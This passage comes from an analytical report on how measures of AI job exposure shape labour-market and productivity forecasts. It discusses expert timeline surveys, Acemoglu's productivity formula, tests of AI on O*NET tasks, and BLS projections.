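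The results for pay are less consistent. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that firms adjusted employment and not base pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment firm Apollo, used records of Claude use to study 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found slower growth in real wages but no detectable effect on employment. They compared whole occupations, not age groups, and average pay in an occupation can fall when its mix of workers changes, even if nobody takes a pay cut.

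*How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* reports that British job postings were 5.5 percent lower in the second quarter of 2025 than they would have been if pre-ChatGPT hiring patterns had continued. Its index predicted better than existing measures, which suggests that a lower threshold and a different list of activities can improve prediction. The extra pay for exposed tasks was about 12 percent lower in 2023/24 than in 2017, but more than five years of that period came before ChatGPT.

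The evidence on where people use AI favours AIOE and ζ in the survey by Bick and colleagues, and the Budget Lab composite in Adhikari's comparison with Claude records. According to the Financial Times, GPT-4's ratings match measured AI use better than those of the newer models that Yin and colleagues tested. The newer ratings may match use better in future if they are correct about tools that people have yet to adopt.

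No index is clearly the best for employment, because nobody knows AI's true effect to compare them with. An index that shows a larger fall in employment may only be better at identifying occupations that shrank for other reasons. The employment gap among young workers narrows when Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen control for the education that occupations require. Education may be a rival explanation for the gap, or it may be how AI causes it, if AI replaces the written knowledge that graduates bring to a first job more easily than the know-how that experienced colleagues have acquired.

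## How the taxonomy carries through to forecasts

An exposure score contains no date or growth rate, so a forecaster has to add assumptions about timing, costs and adoption. Epoch AI's review of the methods notes that only surveys of experts give explicit dates, while exposure scores rate jobs relative to one another. With either method, the unit of work the forecaster starts from affects the result.

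### Tasks or occupations in expert surveys

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. They asked 1,714 respondents when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked 774 the same question about every occupation. In both cases, they told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

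If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the forecast dates for the two should be close together. They were far apart in all three rounds of the survey, according to a table in the LessWrong post *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*.

| Survey round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
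| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

These dates are now mainly of historical interest because AI has advanced so much since 2023, but the gap still shows how much forecasts depend on the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused it, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations. Others may have estimated when firms would adopt the machines, despite the instructions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise describes the occupation date as one that requires economic deployment.

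The order of the questions may also matter. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who thinks of tasks in general. Epoch AI reports that in the 2022 round, the median forecast was about 10 years for all the tasks of truck drivers or retail salespeople, but 80 years for the last occupations.

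An older survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), found a similar delay for the last tasks. It asked people at three AI conferences what share of paid human tasks AI could do. The median forecast gave a 50 percent chance of reaching 90 percent of tasks in 25 years and 99 percent in 50. The respondents therefore expected going from 90 to 99 percent to take as long as reaching 90 percent, so answers to questions about "every" task or job depend heavily on which exceptions come to mind.

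People are also poor at guessing those exceptions. Grace and colleagues sorted the jobs that respondents named as among the last to be automated into O*NET's job families, and the largest group was computer and mathematical occupations, with 91 answers. In the records of Claude use, people use AI most for this group's tasks.

Forecasts for work as a whole are also not just the sum of forecasts for its parts. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the expected dates for the 32 specific tasks included in both moved earlier by an average of one year. The date for all tasks moved earlier by 13 years, and the date for all occupations by 48.

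The format of the question can matter as much as its unit. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they expected an event to reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability of the event by a given year. For machines that can do every task, the 50 percent date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that the published curves also depend on how analysts fit a distribution to each person's answers and how they combine the distributions.

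Newer surveys use other definitions. In April and May 2026, Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel about a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039.

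This definition uses both occupations and tasks. Every occupation has to qualify, but people can still do a tenth of the tasks in each, which removes some of the exceptions that may have made the 2116 date so late. The 2050 date is not directly comparable with the 2047 date because it comes from a different panel. Its members also forecast when they would agree that the system exists, which could be some time after it does.

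In a 2025 survey by AI Futures, described in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecaster expected AI to be better than people at every cognitive task by 2030. The respondents chose to take part in an AI forecasting exercise, so they may expect faster progress than researchers in general. However, their forecasts for 2025 were about right on AI's benchmark scores and too low on its revenue.

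Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, avoided task lists by asking people about their own jobs. Over half of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers. Respondents can count unwritten coordination, which raters working from O*NET cannot. But respondents also decide for themselves what counts as "work", and many of Anthropic's staff do the kind of work in which AI has advanced fastest.

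### From exposed tasks to productivity

The economist Daron Acemoglu used an exposure score to forecast growth in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The calculation multiplies three terms:

productivity gain = share of tasks exposed × share of those worth automating × cost saving per task

Acemoglu took the first term, 19.9 percent, from the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. The second, 23 percent, came from a study of which computer vision tasks would be cheaper to automate than to leave to people. The third, 14.4 percent, is the labour savings in early experiments, about 27 percent, multiplied by labour's share of costs, which is a little over half. Multiplying the three terms (0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144) gives a total rise of about 0.66 percent over ten years in total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital.

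The terms are multiplied together, so doubling the exposed share doubles the gain to 1.32 percent. The table uses Acemoglu's second and third terms but replaces the first with the exposure shares that Bouquet and Sheffi calculated from the 2023 ratings.

| What counts as exposed | Weighted by | Share exposed | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct exposure only | Pay | 15% | 0.50% |
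| Acemoglu's share | Pay | 19.9% | 0.66% |
| Direct, plus half credit for added software | Pay | 40.5% | 1.34% |
| Direct, plus full credit for added software | Labour input | 57% | 1.89% |
| Direct, plus full credit for added software | Pay | 66% | 2.19% |

The forecast also depends on which AI model rates the tasks. If the first term were replaced with the average exposure scores from Yin and colleagues' experiment, which range from 0.14 to 0.51, the gain would range from 0.46 to 1.69 percent.

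These figures overstate the effect of a longer list of exposed tasks if the added tasks are harder to automate profitably. Building software around a language model costs a firm more than buying a chatbot subscription, so fewer than 23 percent of tasks that need such software may be worth automating. A forecaster who raises the share of tasks counted as exposed should therefore usually reconsider the share of those worth automating.

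Other economists reached much higher figures. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) applied the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, which over a decade is about ten times Acemoglu's result. In 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could add about 1.5 points a year to American labour productivity growth over the ten years after firms widely adopted it.

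The share of tasks exposed to AI explains little of the gap between Acemoglu's and Goldman Sachs's forecasts. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could automate about a quarter of work tasks, and putting 25 percent into Acemoglu's formula gives a productivity gain of only 0.83 percent. Most of the gap arises because Goldman Sachs assumes far wider adoption and larger savings, and counts the output of displaced workers who find new jobs. Goldman Sachs also forecasts labour productivity, which rises when firms invest more in equipment, while Acemoglu forecasts total factor productivity, which does not.

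The third term is probably out of date. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found productivity gains of 15 to 30 percent in field experiments and 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials. Producing 15 percent more per hour cuts the time a job takes by about 13 percent, and producing 60 percent more cuts it by 37.5 percent. Combined with Acemoglu's other terms, these time savings give a productivity gain of about 0.3 to 0.9 percent. However, over 70 percent of the experiments covered simple, well-defined tasks, so the savings may be smaller for complex work.

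AI has also improved since those experiments. Sacher and colleagues report that 26 percent of American adults who use AI at work say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59 percent of Anthropic staff. Saving three quarters of the labour on every automated task would raise Acemoglu's result to about 1.8 percent. The survey answers are people's own estimates for tasks that suit AI, so the average saving is likely to be lower.

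Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into an economic model, according to a summary on PyTorch Korea's forum. The median answers from American adults implied economic growth of 5.4 percent in 2030, and those from Anthropic staff implied 17.1 percent. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to the gap. Both figures are far above Acemoglu's, but they follow from people's expectations and are not the researchers' own forecasts.

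Acemoglu's formula adds up savings task by task, so it leaves out the effects of tasks in a job depending on one another. It also leaves out new products and faster scientific research. These omissions matter more if AI makes major discoveries. When Sacher and colleagues surveyed American adults and Anthropic staff, 39 percent of the adults and 91 percent of the staff expected AI to make discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize by 2030.

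Economists who assume the same pace of AI progress still disagree about its effect on work. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports on a March 2026 study by Karger and colleagues in which economists forecast the share of American adults in the labour force in 2050. The share was 62.6 percent in 2025. The median forecast for 2050 is 59.2 percent if AI progress is slow and 55.0 percent if it is rapid, a difference of 4.2 points. Within the rapid scenario, the forecasts at the 10th and 90th percentiles are 15.5 points apart.

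### Testing AI on O*NET tasks

A third kind of forecast extrapolates from trends in tests of what AI can do. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025 on work drawn from O*NET's task statements.

GPT-4 first picked out tasks on which a language model could save at least 10 percent of the time, a much lower bar than the 50 percent in the 2023 exposure ratings. This left 11,768 of 18,786 tasks, or 62.6 percent. GPT-5 then turned each task statement into written assignments of about 150 words that contained all the necessary information. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation checked that an assignment was realistic and rated five models' answers to it from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A score of 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.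 The July 2026 version covers 6,648 tasks and about 60,000 ratings.

| Standard the answer had to meet | Success rate, all models tested | Projected success rate in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable without edits | 60% | 88–97% |
| At least as good as an average worker's | 49.7% | 85–96% |
| Better than an average worker's | 27% | 78–91% |

Success rates fell slowly as tasks got longer. For the best models of mid-2024, Mertens and colleagues estimate a success rate of 67 percent on tasks that take a person about six minutes, 57 percent on tasks of median length, and 44 percent on tasks that take about five days. On 90-minute tasks, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in mid-2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. At that pace, the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, and the projection for 2030 assumes this trend continues.

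METR, which evaluates AI models, found that success rates fall much faster as tasks get longer in its tests on software and research tasks. Mertens and colleagues calculate that a model that succeeds on 60 percent of tasks of a given length would succeed on 53 percent of tasks ten times as long under their slope, and 34 percent under METR's. A steep slope implies that AI goes from failing to succeeding at a particular kind of task within a short time, while a flat one implies that it improves gradually at nearly everything. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the kind of task may explain the difference, because METR's tasks mostly have a definite right answer and theirs often do not.

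The choice of tasks therefore affects whether forecasters predict sudden or gradual change. When success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, the length of task that AI can handle appears to grow very fast. Mertens and colleagues calculate that it doubles every 2.7 months at a fixed success rate. They prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself because, if the line were nearly flat, even a slight rise in success would give a still shorter doubling time.

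Mertens and colleagues' projection is also sensitive to the data and the form of the model. The first version, from March 2026, used about 17,000 ratings and projected 80 to 95 percent success by 2029. They call their estimates an upper bound because computing power may not keep growing as fast. Progress on METR's tests, however, has been quick. In April 2026, the longest software tasks a model could complete with 80 percent success took a person an hour and a half. On May 8, METR added an Anthropic model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, already within the range that Forecasting Research's median respondents had expected for the end of the year.

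### What self-contained tasks leave out

The success rates apply only to tasks that passed the 10 percent screen. If AI succeeds on 88 to 97 percent of them by 2030, it will be able to do at least the written part of 55 to 61 percent of O*NET's tasks. That may not amount to the same share of the work, because many of these tasks also include physical work or conversations, and tasks differ in how long they take.

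The success rate is 69.0 percent for installation, maintenance and repair, the highest of any occupational group, and 49.8 percent for legal work, the lowest. The test did not include physical repairs, so the repair figure covers only related writing and advice. A forecaster who applied these rates to whole occupations would be misled into concluding that mechanics are more at risk than lawyers.

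Each assignment also had to include everything needed to complete it, which excludes work with files and software and repeated exchanges with other people. An assignment based on the hypothetical paralegal's drafting would include the facts of the case, which the paralegal normally has to collect from lawyers and clients. Mertens and colleagues dropped 232 tasks for which they could not generate enough valid assignments. GPT-5 wrote the assignments from the task statements, so they are unlikely to include work that O*NET omits.

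Some design choices could make AI look worse than it is. Answers could not exceed 700 words, and each model got a standard prompt and had no tools. The models could not ask questions or check sources, as current AI agents can. It is therefore unclear whether the success rates are too high or too low for a whole text-based job, but they are probably too high for tasks whose main difficulty is finding out what someone wants.

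OpenAI's GDPval (2025) covers fewer occupations but uses more realistic tasks. Professionals from 44 occupations, in the sectors that contribute most to the American economy, wrote tasks based on their own work. Many tasks come with reference files and require a finished document, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Other professionals compared AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In the first results, published that September, the best model matched or beat the expert on just under half of the tasks.

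GDPval also uses O*NET to choose its occupations, picking those whose tasks are mostly digital. It leaves out manual jobs, and we can infer little from its results about occupations in which digital work is a small part. Unlike Mertens and colleagues' design, GDPval gives the model files, but the model still gets the request and the background all at once. In both GDPval and the agent benchmark by Vidgen and colleagues, people have already done the coordinating, so rising scores on these tests are good evidence that AI can produce finished work from clear instructions, but weaker evidence that a firm could do without the person who used to produce it.

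### Official projections and the cost of robots

The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) keeps AI exposure separate from its employment forecasts. In August 2026 it published four exposure categories based on percentile ranks, so the categories would stay the same if AI became twice as capable at every kind of work. The categories combine scores from five sources. For 75 of the 831 occupations, BLS estimated at least one score from the other sources and the occupation's broad group. BLS acknowledges that all five sources treat a job as a set of independent parts and ignore bottlenecks and tasks that support one another.

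The Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections start from historical trends and assume that technology will advance at about its past pace, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. Staff use exposure scores to decide which occupations to research first, and they adjust an occupation's figures conservatively and only where they find convincing evidence. According to Bureau slides on generative AI, staff began with Felten and colleagues' ability-based scores and later updated them with Eloundou and colleagues' task-based ones.

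The choice of taxonomy can affect an official projection even though no formula connects the two. If a score misses an occupation, staff may not examine it, and its projection will continue the historical trend. If they do examine it, they base the size of the adjustment on their research, not on the score.

Occupations with high exposure to AI are often projected to grow. TechInformed reports that BLS projects 7 percent employment growth in computer and mathematical occupations from 2025 to 2035, compared with almost 4 percent for all occupations. BLS projects 35 percent growth for data scientists, partly because of demand for AI systems. *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research* (Upjohn Institute, 2026) describes a study by Michael Horrigan, the institute's president, and Erik Vasilauskas, who found that BLS's earlier projections, for 2024 to 2034, showed growth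 at every level of exposure.

Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations that BLS had flagged as exposed to AI, with about 10 million jobs, fell 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew 0.8 percent. One year of data cannot show that AI caused the difference. Within the group, customer service representatives lost many jobs but medical secretaries grew fast, which fits Bick and colleagues' finding that medical secretaries use AI far less than their exposure score predicts.

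The contrast between technical exposure and cost is largest for robots. Anthropic's robot index, published in September 2026, estimates that 80 percent of working time is exposed to robots or language models, but that robots are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3 percent of tasks. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures time and includes language models, while the second counts tasks and covers only robots. But a forecaster who used only the first would miss most of the reason people still do physical work.

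Putting 80 percent into Acemoglu's formula would give a productivity gain of 2.65 percent, four times the original result, but this assumes that 23 percent of robot tasks are worth automating. That figure came from computer vision, which needs cameras and software but no machine that can lift or carry. Cheaper robots would raise the 0.3 percent without any change in the task list or the exposure scores, so a forecast of physical automation depends more on how fast robot prices fall than on how finely the taxonomy divides the work.
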